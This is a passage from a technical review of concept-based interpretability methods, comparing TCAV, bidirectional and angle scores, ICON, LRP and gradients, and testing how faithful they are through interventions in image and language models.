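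The difference between logits and probabilities may explain some odd results in the insect study. In the ResNet50 trained on caddisflies, "surface water" scored 0.97 for "present" and 0.95 for "absent". De la Brosse and colleagues describe this as the concept influencing both classes. These networks have a separate logit for each class, so a concept can raise both. If it raises them equally, the prediction doesn't change. Subtracting one logit's sensitivity from the other's would show which class becomes more likely.

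### Suppressor variables

A network may also give a negative weight to a feature that isn't evidence against the class, in order to correct another feature. Statisticians call the negatively weighted feature a suppressor variable. In the earlier example, a network that detects stripes by computing a₁ − a₂ gives the brightness unit, a₂, a weight of −1 only to cancel the brightness in a₁.

For a picture with stripes of strength 1 and a brightness of 2, the activation is (3, 2) and the logit is 1. The basic LRP rule gives the units relevances of 3 and −2. If the picture becomes one unit brighter, the activation changes to (4, 3) and the logit is still 1, so the −2 does not mean that bright pictures are less likely to be striped.

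Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how common explanation methods treat this kind of feature. In their model, one feature contains the class signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. For the best possible classifier, the ratio of the weights is

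w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01. The noise feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only feature related to the class, so ranking the features by magnitude would put the noise feature first.

The gradient, integrated gradients and several other popular methods gave the noise feature, a suppressor, a nonzero score. So did a test that removes each feature and measures the increase in the classifier's error. The pattern approach gave the noise feature a score of exactly zero. The result of deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind several LRP rules, depends on the reference point. If the reference point is an estimate of the noise, the suppressor receives no relevance.

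Whether a nonzero score is a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features statistically related to the target should count as important. That requirement is too strict for testing what a network computes. The stripe detector uses its second unit, since setting that unit to 0 would raise the logit from 1 to 3. But the argument is a good reason not to treat the sign of a score as a fact about zebras.

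Using directions instead of units resolves part of the disagreement. Making a picture brighter moves its activation along (1, 1), and the detector's gradient is (1, −1), so the sensitivity to brightness is 1 − 1 = 0. The filter direction for brightness, (0, 1), gives a sensitivity of −1. Pahde and colleagues ran a simulation with the same gradient and concept direction, and rotated the noise in the data. The pattern-CAV's sensitivity stayed at zero, while the sensitivity of the classifier's CAV changed with the angle of the noise.

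Suppressors can also mislead a fairness audit. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove the variation it causes in other, informative features. Suppose a medical network subtracts the normal effect of age from a blood measurement. Its sensitivity to the unit for age would be negative, even though the network does not treat old age as a sign of good health.

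### An early test of signs

Before most of this work on concepts, Ancona and colleagues tested whether pixel scores had the correct sign. They set random groups of pixels to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of those pixels' scores. In a digit network, removing pixels with negative scores raised the output, so the negative evidence was real. But gradient times input, the epsilon version of LRP and integrated gradients all predicted the sign of a pixel's effect poorly in Inception v3, a much larger network.

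That result is from 2017 and concerns single pixels. A CAV combines many units, and some of the noise may cancel out, so the result doesn't show how often concept scores have the wrong sign.

### Keeping the sign and some of the size

Graziani and colleagues proposed an alternative to counting signs, the bidirectional score:

Br = R² × (mean of S) / (standard deviation of S).

R² measures how well the regression predicts the concept in new pictures, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers take the mean and standard deviation over the sensitivities of a class's pictures. They then divide each concept's score by the largest absolute score, so the results lie between −1 and 1.

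In the earlier table of invented sensitivities, "striped" had a higher TCAV score than "grass" even though its mean sensitivity was negative. If R² is the same for both concepts, the bidirectional score is −0.38 for "striped" and 1 for "grass", which reverses the order.

Graziani and colleagues compared the two scores in a network that detects breast tumours in microscope images. The concepts were the area of the cell nuclei and three measures of their texture.

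| Score | Area | Contrast | Uniformity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Bidirectional | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.53 | −1.00 |

The scores for area indicate opposite directions of effect. Only 34% of the images had a positive sensitivity, but the mean was positive, so a minority of images with larger effects must have outweighed the rest.

In a network that distinguishes handwritten ones from zeros, the concept "area" had a bidirectional score of −1 and a TCAV score of 0. Graziani and colleagues say that TCAV failed to identify area as relevant. This criticism is a little unfair, because a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1 in Kim and colleagues' two-sided test, since both are equally far from 0.5.

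The bidirectional score measures consistency more than size. A concept whose sensitivities have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has a ratio of 10, while one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5 has a ratio of 1. If every picture has the same sensitivity, as at the penultimate layer of many networks, the standard deviation is zero and the score is infinite. The scaling also guarantees that at least one concept reaches 1 or −1, even if no concept matters much.

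### Ignoring small sensitivities

Another option is to count a picture only if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold. Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, considered this as a way to remove noise from TCAV scores. Unlike the gradual vote in α-TCAV, this rule depends on the size of the sensitivity, not on how certain its sign is.

De la Brosse and colleagues compared sensitivity thresholds of 0.05 and zero in the insect study. They scaled both the gradient and the CAV to length 1, so each sensitivity was a cosine between −1 and 1. They called a result ambiguous when a concept's scores for "present" and "absent" were both above 0.5 or both below it. Of 75 cases, 27 were ambiguous with a threshold of 0.05 and 12 with a threshold of zero. They concluded that the higher threshold discarded weak but biologically meaningful signals.

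The threshold could have caused much of the difference. It applies only to positive values, so a sensitivity of 0.02 counts the same as one of −0.8. In the ResNet50 trained on stoneflies, the threshold lowered the score of "linear bodies of water", such as streams and ditches, for the class "present" from 0.79 to 0.03. Someone who treated 0.5 as neutral would think that streams count strongly against the presence of stoneflies, although none of the sensitivities had changed. Reporting the shares of sensitivities above 0.05, below −0.05 and in between would avoid this.

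Fewer ambiguous cases are also weak evidence that small signals are meaningful. If the gradients in this network lie along one line, even a random CAV will usually score 0.90 and 0.25, or 0.10 and 0.75, for the two classes, and neither result is ambiguous by the researchers' definition.

### Measuring the angle

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the sign by averaging the angle between the CAV and the gradient instead of counting. They studied networks that grade spoken English from 0 to 6. Their measure is

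B = average of (1 − cosine between v and g).

A value of 1 means the grade is insensitive to the concept. More of the concept raises the grade when the value is below 1 and lowers the grade when the value is above 1.

The table shows their results for a BERT-based grader, which reads transcripts of the answers. The score gap is the difference in average human grade between speakers with and without the attribute. "A2 or above" means at least an elementary level of English.

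| Concept | Score gap | B, layer with 600 units | B, layer with 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 or above | 2.51 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Dutch speaker | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Gujarati speaker | −0.45 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Female | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.11 |

The value of 0.52 for Dutch speakers doesn't establish bias. They were better at English on average in the data, so their CAV may partly represent proficiency, which should raise the grade. Labroo and colleagues therefore compare each value with the score gap. They also require a classifier to detect the concept with reasonable accuracy. The classifier for "female" in the 20-unit layer was only 51.8% accurate, and guessing gives 50%, so the value of 1.11 is weak evidence of any effect.

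They conclude that the BERT grader becomes more sensitive to proficiency closer to its output. But layer size alone could explain why B moves further from 1, because cosines are larger by chance in smaller layers. The cosine between two random directions in a layer with m units is typically about 1/√m in size, which is 0.04 for 600 units and 0.22 for 20. The cosine for "Dutch speaker" is about 2.2 times this size in the larger layer and 2.1 times in the smaller one. For "A2 or above", it falls from 4.7 times to 2.4 times. Random directions are only a rough baseline, and CAVs for random groups of speakers would be a better one.

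The method used to estimate the CAV also affected the result. Labroo and colleagues re-estimated the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features. For the same grader, B for "Dutch speaker" in the 20-unit layer rose from 0.52 to 0.92, which indicates almost no sensitivity.

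## Do the scores match what happens when the concept is changed?

Concept sensitivity and concept relevance both estimate the effect of changing a concept without changing it. A researcher can check these estimates by changing the concept, running the network again and comparing the new output with the original. A score is faithful if it agrees with the measured difference.

The two scores need different checks because sensitivity describes the effect of a small step along the CAV, while relevance describes the effect of removing the concept. In the earlier two-unit example, the zebra logit is 2a₁ − a₂, the CAV for "striped" is (0.8, −0.6), and a picture with activation (3, 1) has a logit of 5. For this picture, the concept's sensitivity score is 2.2 and its relevance score is 3.96. A step of 0.1 along the CAV changes the activation to (3.08, 0.94) and raises the logit to 5.22, an increase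 of 0.1 × 2.2. Removing the activation's component along the CAV changes the activation to (1.56, 2.08) and lowers the logit to 1.04, a drop of 3.96. Both scores are exact here because the logit is a linear function of the activation, but either can be wrong in a nonlinear network.

Passing this check shows only that the scores correctly describe the network's response to one vector. If that vector points partly towards grass, both scores can pass and still be wrong about how much the network depends on stripes. To test that dependence, the researcher has to change the stripes in the picture.

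### Ways to change a concept

Every intervention relies on assumptions, and a disagreement between a score and an intervention can come from either one.

| What the researcher changes | Example | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | Painting a dog out of a photograph | Nothing else changes, and the new picture still looks natural |
| The activation along a direction | Subtracting the part that lies along a CAV | The direction stands for the concept |
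| Whole units | Setting a channel to zero | The channel stands for one concept, and zero means "absent" |
| An activation, using one from another input | Copying a unit's value from a similar sentence | The two inputs differ only in the concept |
| The training data | Retraining without a suspected shortcut | The new network is otherwise like the old one |

Changing an activation can also produce one unlike any the network normally computes. Adding two units of "striped" to the activation (3, 1) gives (4.6, −0.2). If the layer ends with a ReLU, its units can never be negative, so the later layers were never trained on a value like −0.2. An edit can also combine values that are each possible but that no picture would produce together. A large change in the logit may then be due to the unusual activation rather than the change in the concept.

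One partial safeguard is to make an equally large change that has nothing to do with the concept. Elazar and colleagues did this by deleting random directions from BERT as well as grammatical ones. If the unrelated change has the same effect, the original result is not evidence about the concept.

### Pictures with written captions

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV, with user-defined CAVs, on the four networks they had trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each network's training data had a different proportion of incorrect captions. For each class, they estimated one CAV for the pictures and another for the captions. For the caption CAVs, they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption so that only the words were recognisable.

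The intervention removed the captions from the test pictures. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high too. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture concept's TCAV score both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Kim and colleagues compare the two quantities by eye, for two classes and four networks, and they call the ground truth approximate. Removing the captions tests whether the network can do well with the picture alone, but not how much a caption affects its prediction when one is present, since a network that has learned to use both could still do well without captions.

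In the later experiment with coloured tags in *Visual-TCAV*, the objects' TCAV scores stayed nearly the same in four of the five networks, even though reliance on the tags grew.

### Generated skin lesions

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained image classifiers to detect one dermatological concept each, so the target was known, then tested whether TCAV and other methods could identify it. The TCAV tests used user-defined CAVs.

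Rahman and colleagues' main alternative to TCAV, which they call a counterfactual audit, was to change the concept in the picture. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, to generate images of skin lesions. The model has seven settings, one for each feature on a dermatologists' checklist, such as irregular pigmentation or a blue-whitish veil. Raising one setting from 0 to 1, while keeping the starting noise and the other settings fixed, should produce the same lesion with more of that feature. They measure the feature's effect as the resulting change in the classifier's logit.

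The generator needed correcting before it was usable. At first, 79% to 85% of its typical melanoma and benign images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images, because the average value of the starting noise largely determined the average colour of the finished image. A correction reduced this to between 7% and 13%. The colour error mattered because colour alone could change a melanoma classifier's logit by 0.8 to 2.5 points on average.

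The settings also interfered with each other. Rahman and colleagues measured what each setting changed with a separate network trained on experts' labels. Four of the seven settings raised the reading for their own feature more than any other setting did. These were the settings for pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), blood vessels, pigmentation and regression (scar-like areas where a lesion has faded). But the pigmentation setting raised the reading for blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and for pigmentation by only 3.2.

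### A control that learned the wrong concept

Rahman and colleagues set their success criterion in advance, and their audit did not meet it. They trained one of the test classifiers to detect blue-whitish veil by distinguishing the quarter of the images with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest. But veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images had a label of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in blood vessels.

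The classifier therefore had a better reason to learn blood vessels than veil. Raising the setting for blood vessels changed its logit by 4.9 points, and raising the one for veil changed it by 1.2. The audit had probably given a reasonable description of a badly designed control. (The veil setting was also one of the three that did not work well, so the 1.2 is hard to interpret.)

TCAV passed the same test. Rahman and colleagues had chosen the example pictures for the veil CAV using the same labels they used to train the classifier, so the CAV was mixed up with the same other features. With this kind of control, a method that works can fail the test, and one that shares the control's error can pass.

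They then built better controls by pairing images with high and low labels for each concept that were similar in the other six features, and training classifiers to tell the two groups apart. They trained four classifiers for each of four concepts, which gave 16 matched controls. A classifier passed the audit if the setting for its target had the largest significant positive effect in at least three of four groups of generated images. For TCAV, the target had to have the highest average score of the seven concepts, and differ significantly from random CAVs, in at least six of eight combinations of layer, concept images and test images.

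In the table, "Agreement" is the average rank correlation between the scores of networks with the same design but different random starts. "Shuffled labels" is the largest effect in a network trained on shuffled melanoma labels, divided by the typical largest effect in real melanoma classifiers. Where necessary, the effects are adjusted for the spread of each network's logits.

| Method | Targets found | Agreement | Shuffled labels |
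|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| TCAV, the researchers' own code | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| TCAV, Captum's default settings | 0 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| Regression on concept readings | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

The regression predicts a classifier's logit for real images from readings of the seven concepts and the average colour, without any intervention. Its perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the matching had removed most of the correlation between concepts that usually makes a regression unreliable.

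The audit also had an advantage, because the labels used to train the generator also defined the controls. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the test with labels from their separate network, the audit found the target in all 12 controls, for three concepts. They had too few matched pairs to test regression structures, and they did not run TCAV on these controls.

TCAV did poorly partly because, in two of the three network designs, only averaging and a linear step follow the last layer tested, so a single CAV's score there can only be 0 or 1. Captum's scores were exactly 0 or 1 in 96% of cases. This limit doesn't explain TCAV's failure on the third design, vision transformers, where it missed the target in all four matched controls. The CAVs were the weights of linear classifiers, so the result doesn't show how pattern directions would have performed.

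### What the audit found in melanoma classifiers

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 networks on shuffled melanoma labels, to see what the audit finds when there is no real dependence to detect. Under the usual significance test, 13% of the effects were still positive and significant. That test treats each generated picture as separate evidence, but the question is whether one network differs from another. Four of the 18 networks would have passed as pigmentation detectors.

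Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma logit in all 15 real melanoma classifiers trained on one dataset, by 3.1 points on average, and in all six trained on another, by 4.0 points. Relative to the spread of each network's logits, this was about four times the average effect in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Some of the effect could have come from the accompanying veil, but the logit still rose by about 2 points in the 31 series of images where pigmentation rose more than any other feature.

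The results for blood vessels show how an intervention can mislead. The regression on real images ranked blood vessels as the most important concept in all six of the main classifiers, but raising the setting for them increased the logit by only 0.3 points on average. Rahman and colleagues estimated that the increase in blood vessels raised the logit by 0.4 to 1.25 points, but that the same setting also reduced other features, which lowered it by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Someone who judged the regression by the audit would have attributed the mismatch to the regression, although the generator partly caused it.

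### Scores that absorb correlated concepts

Rane and colleagues designed ICON decomposition to avoid crediting a concept with variation due to other concepts that often occur with it. ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct output. It finds the combination of concepts and the combination of units that vary together most strongly, removes them from the data, and repeats the search. Within each combination, ICON credits the concept with the largest weight with all the variation it can explain, then credits the next concept only with variation that remains unexplained.

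Suppose age could explain 30% of a layer's variation and income 20%, but 18 of those 20 percentage points overlap with age. If age has the larger weight, it gets 30% and income gets 2%. ICON also reports the remaining 68% as unexplained. Assigning the overlap to the concept with the larger weight is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. If the network relied on income and age only accompanied it, ICON would still assign the shared 18 points to age.

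The evaluation of ICON used 90 networks and generated pictures of coloured shapes. The generator made it possible to vary one concept at a time and measure how much a layer's activations changed. The evaluation compared these true shares with ICON's and with the results of seven other methods, including TCAV scores for two kinds of user-defined CAVs. To make the TCAV scores comparable, each was converted to its distance from 0.5, divided by 0.5.

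The error measure ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers closest to the output, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22. The best of the other methods, both based on regression, had errors of 0.52 and 0.39, and the CAVs did no better. Correlations between concepts were a major reason for the errors. When an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, its score from a linear probe rose at least eightfold, while its score from ICON rose by at most 20%.

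The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because the true shares measure how much a concept changes the layer, not how much it changes the output. In the earlier example with a unit for a green background, the background would have a large true share even though it doesn't affect the zebra logit. A TCAV score that correctly indicated no effect on the logit would count as an error. Rane and colleagues also point out that CAV scores are not shares of variation, so some of the measured error comes from a difference in scale.

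Their experiment with skin images avoids part of this problem. They took a melanoma classifier trained on images that never showed the edge of a microscope lens, and added a lens edge to some of the melanomas in the test images. Across nine versions of the test set, the correlation between the lens edge and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network was the same each time, so the importance of the lens edge should have stayed the same, presumably close to zero. ICON scored it below 1% in the last two layers. Both kinds of TCAV score were high, and they went up and down as the test set changed.

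A likely explanation is that the CAV changed. As more of the lens pictures show melanomas, the direction from "no lens" to "lens" points more towards melanoma, and the network is sensitive to melanoma. Computing the CAV as a difference of means does not prevent this.

A second test used a network that had learned to rely on the lens. Rane and colleagues added timestamps, which the network had never seen, mostly or partly to pictures with a lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1% of the total importance. The difference-of-means CAV gave it about 9%, and the linear classifier's CAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test set.

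A network can respond to something absent from its training data, so the lens's zero importance is expected here, not measured. ICON's result at the logits makes zero importance more plausible, because a lens that strongly affected the output should have explained some of the output's variation.

ICON doesn't change the network or the picture, so its results also need checking. When Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, ICON attributed the output mainly to the person's sex. They then retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. This supports ICON, although a smaller training sample may also have lowered the accuracy. In this experiment, they compared ICON only with linear probes, not with CAVs.

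### Why removal tests favour contributions

To compare gradients with relevance, researchers usually rank the parts of a network by their scores, remove the highest-ranked parts first, and measure how quickly the output falls. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) worked out which scores must perform best on such a test at the last layer before the logits. Their concepts are directions that an algorithm extracts from the activations without user-defined examples.

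They write the activation as a sum of concepts, a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, where uᵢ is the amount of concept i and vᵢ is its direction. With class weights w and a constant b, the logit is

Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ·w) + b.

Setting concept i to zero therefore lowers the logit by exactly uᵢ(vᵢ·w). Take two invented concepts for the class "espresso":

| Concept | Amount | Slope of the logit | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
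| Foam | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cup handle | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Removing the handle lowers the logit four times as much as removing the foam. Gradient times input correctly ranks the handle first, but the plain gradient ranks the foam first because the foam has the larger slope.

Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods based on hiding concepts all give the best possible ranking at this layer. When the only later layer is linear, as it is here, these scores differ only by constants that don't affect the order. The paper's derivation wrongly includes a factor of one half for integrated gradients, but this doesn't affect the order either. The basic LRP rule gives the same contributions, because in this case they don't depend on how later layers are treated.

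This result depends on the intervention. If the test added one unit of each concept instead of removing it, foam would raise the logit by 5 and the handle by 1, exactly as the plain gradient predicts. The gradient is a sensitivity score, so a mismatch with a removal test does not mean that it measures sensitivity incorrectly.

The proof applies only to the approximate activation, Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ, not the original. With the extraction method that Fel and colleagues prefer, the relative error of the approximation was 0.57 in ResNet50, so the approximation left out a good deal of the activation. There is no such guarantee for earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear, and the eight methods they tested were less faithful there on average.

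### Removing channels from image networks

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) ran a removal test at many layers of four networks. UNet and DeepLabV3+ outline objects in a picture, and YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 draw boxes around them. The researchers treated each channel as a concept, so they scored channels rather than user-defined CAVs.

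They set the channels to zero in order of their scores and measured how much the output fell, averaging over 100 predictions. A higher number in the table means the output fell faster.

| Ranking method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
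| LRP, positive-only rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Largest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel at zero and restoring the highest-ranked ones first. Across the two tests and four networks, the gradient did best in three cases and one of the LRP rules did best in the other five.

That count favors LRP, which had three chances to beat the gradient in each case. On its own, the epsilon rule beat the gradient in four of the eight cases, and the gamma rule beat it in five. The type of network mattered more than the choice of rule. The gradient did better than the epsilon rule in both networks that outline objects, and worse in both that draw boxes around them. Both scores were clearly better than choosing the most active channels.

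Dreyer and colleagues also changed one concept in both the picture and the activations. They had found that YOLOv6 used channels for dogs when it detected frisbees. Setting those channels to zero lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in pictures that contained a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. When they painted the dog out of one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Because both interventions weakened frisbee detection, it is less likely that either result was caused by unnatural activations or a poor edit.

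### Replacing activations in language models

In language models, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input instead of with zero. One standard test uses sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary", and a second version with the names swapped. The researcher runs the model on the first sentence, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second, and measures how the difference between the two names' logits changes.

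This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a)·g,

where a is the component's original activation and a′ is the replacement. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP:

estimated effect = (a′ − a)·c.

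Here c has the same role as the context vector in concept relevance. The reference point is the activation for the other sentence, so zero doesn't mean "absent" in either formula.

They compared both estimates with the measured effects in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences. They scored the models' own components: the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the MLPs (the small feed-forward networks between attention layers), and the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. The table gives the correlation with the measured effects for five of the models.

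| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: LRP | Attention: gradient | Attention: LRP | MLPs: gradient | MLPs: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

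LRP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and component. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. These results are the strongest evidence that relevance can be more faithful than a gradient, but the two methods were often close for attention, and LRP did much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than in the smaller models.

The choice of LRP rules helps explain the result. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic rule for linear layers, which treats them just as a gradient does, and no special rule for attention. Their method differed from a gradient in treating the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant, replacing the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input, and splitting relevance equally where two quantities are multiplied. The comparison is therefore between an ordinary gradient and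 one corrected at these three kinds of step. It doesn't show that LRP with other rules, such as the positive-only rule, would do better than a gradient.

The correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would still be perfect if every estimate were ten times too large. The test covers a single task, with sentences built from three templates. On another task, choosing the correct verb form, relevance patching was about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps and needed less computation.

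### Different scores, different parts of the model

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied relevance patching and a version of integrated gradients to six tasks in five language models. Like Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, they scored the models' own parts. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

For each task, they kept the components that were in the top 10% for at least half the examples. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of components in both, divided by the number in at least one. When the two methods were applied to the same task, their selections had an overlap of 0.23. When integrated gradients was applied to two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56, so changing the scoring method altered the selection more than changing the task did.

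For most tasks, setting the selected components to zero lowered accuracy more than removing an equally large random selection. But removing the components selected for a different task lowered it nearly as much, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for integrated gradients and 5.4 for relevance patching. Many of the selected components were important for almost anything the model did. Selections of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but the selected neurons mostly changed from one example to the next.

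The same control would be useful for CAVs. If removing the "striped" direction lowers the zebra logit more than removing a random direction does, the network depends on that direction in some way. Also removing the "spotted" and "furry" directions, each on its own, would show whether the effect is specific to stripes.

### Evidence against relevance

Leave-one-out is a simpler removal test that removes one input feature, records the change in the output, and restores the feature before removing the next. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test LRP on input features such as words, but does not use CAVs.

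The first example is a function that multiplies three inputs, y = x₁x₂x₃, with values 2, 3 and 4. A network can compute the product as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃), and it gets 24 either way. AttnLRP's rule splits relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication. The last row of the table shows gradient times input for comparison.

| Score | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
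| Output lost when the input is set to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| LRP for (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP for x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The relevance scores depend on the order in which the inputs are multiplied, even though that order doesn't change the network's output. You et al. found the same problem in small trained networks with a simplified form of attention. In this example, gradient times input exactly matches the effect of removing each input, because the product is linear in each input when the other two stay fixed. But its scores add up to three times the output. A method that conserves relevance must have scores that add up to the output itself, so it could not match all three removals. The example therefore shows a conflict between two desirable properties as much as an error in LRP.

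You et al. also compared AttnLRP with a version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, using BERT models that classify film reviews. The constant-weight version agreed better with leave-one-out, and most of the benefit came from the middle and later layers. Both methods are forms of LRP, so the comparison doesn't show that a gradient would do better than either.

AttnLRP had done better than the constant-weight version in earlier tests that removed or restored many words in sequence. Those tests can disagree with leave-one-out because words can substitute for each other. If "superb" and "delightful" are each enough to make a review positive, leave-one-out would give both a score of zero, even though removing both changes the verdict. The same problem would arise for a concept with a close substitute in the same picture.

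### Both scores for the same CAV

None of these studies computes both a gradient score and an LRP relevance for the same user-defined CAV and checks them against an intervention. The experiments with user-defined CAVs tested gradients, and the comparisons between gradients and LRP used channels, neurons or larger components. A CAV combines many units, so errors in the individual units' scores could cancel out or add up.

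The closest comparisons use integrated gradients instead of LRP. Schrouff and colleagues compared TCAV with their integrated score on networks that had learned to ignore colour, and *Visual-TCAV* compared TCAV with contributions in the networks trained on tagged pictures. In both, the contributions followed the network's behaviour more closely than TCAV did. This is a reason to measure contribution when asking how much a concept counted, but it doesn't show whether LRP or a gradient is the better way to calculate contribution.

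The matched controls in the melanoma study would be a good place to test this. A researcher could estimate one CAV for each target and calculate both its sensitivity and its relevance. They could then test the sensitivity by moving the activations a small step along the CAV, and the relevance by removing the CAV's component from the activations. Edited pictures would test whether either result holds for the concept itself. If a score failed the test on activations, the problem would be how it was calculated. If it passed that test but failed on well-edited pictures, the problem would more likely be the CAV.
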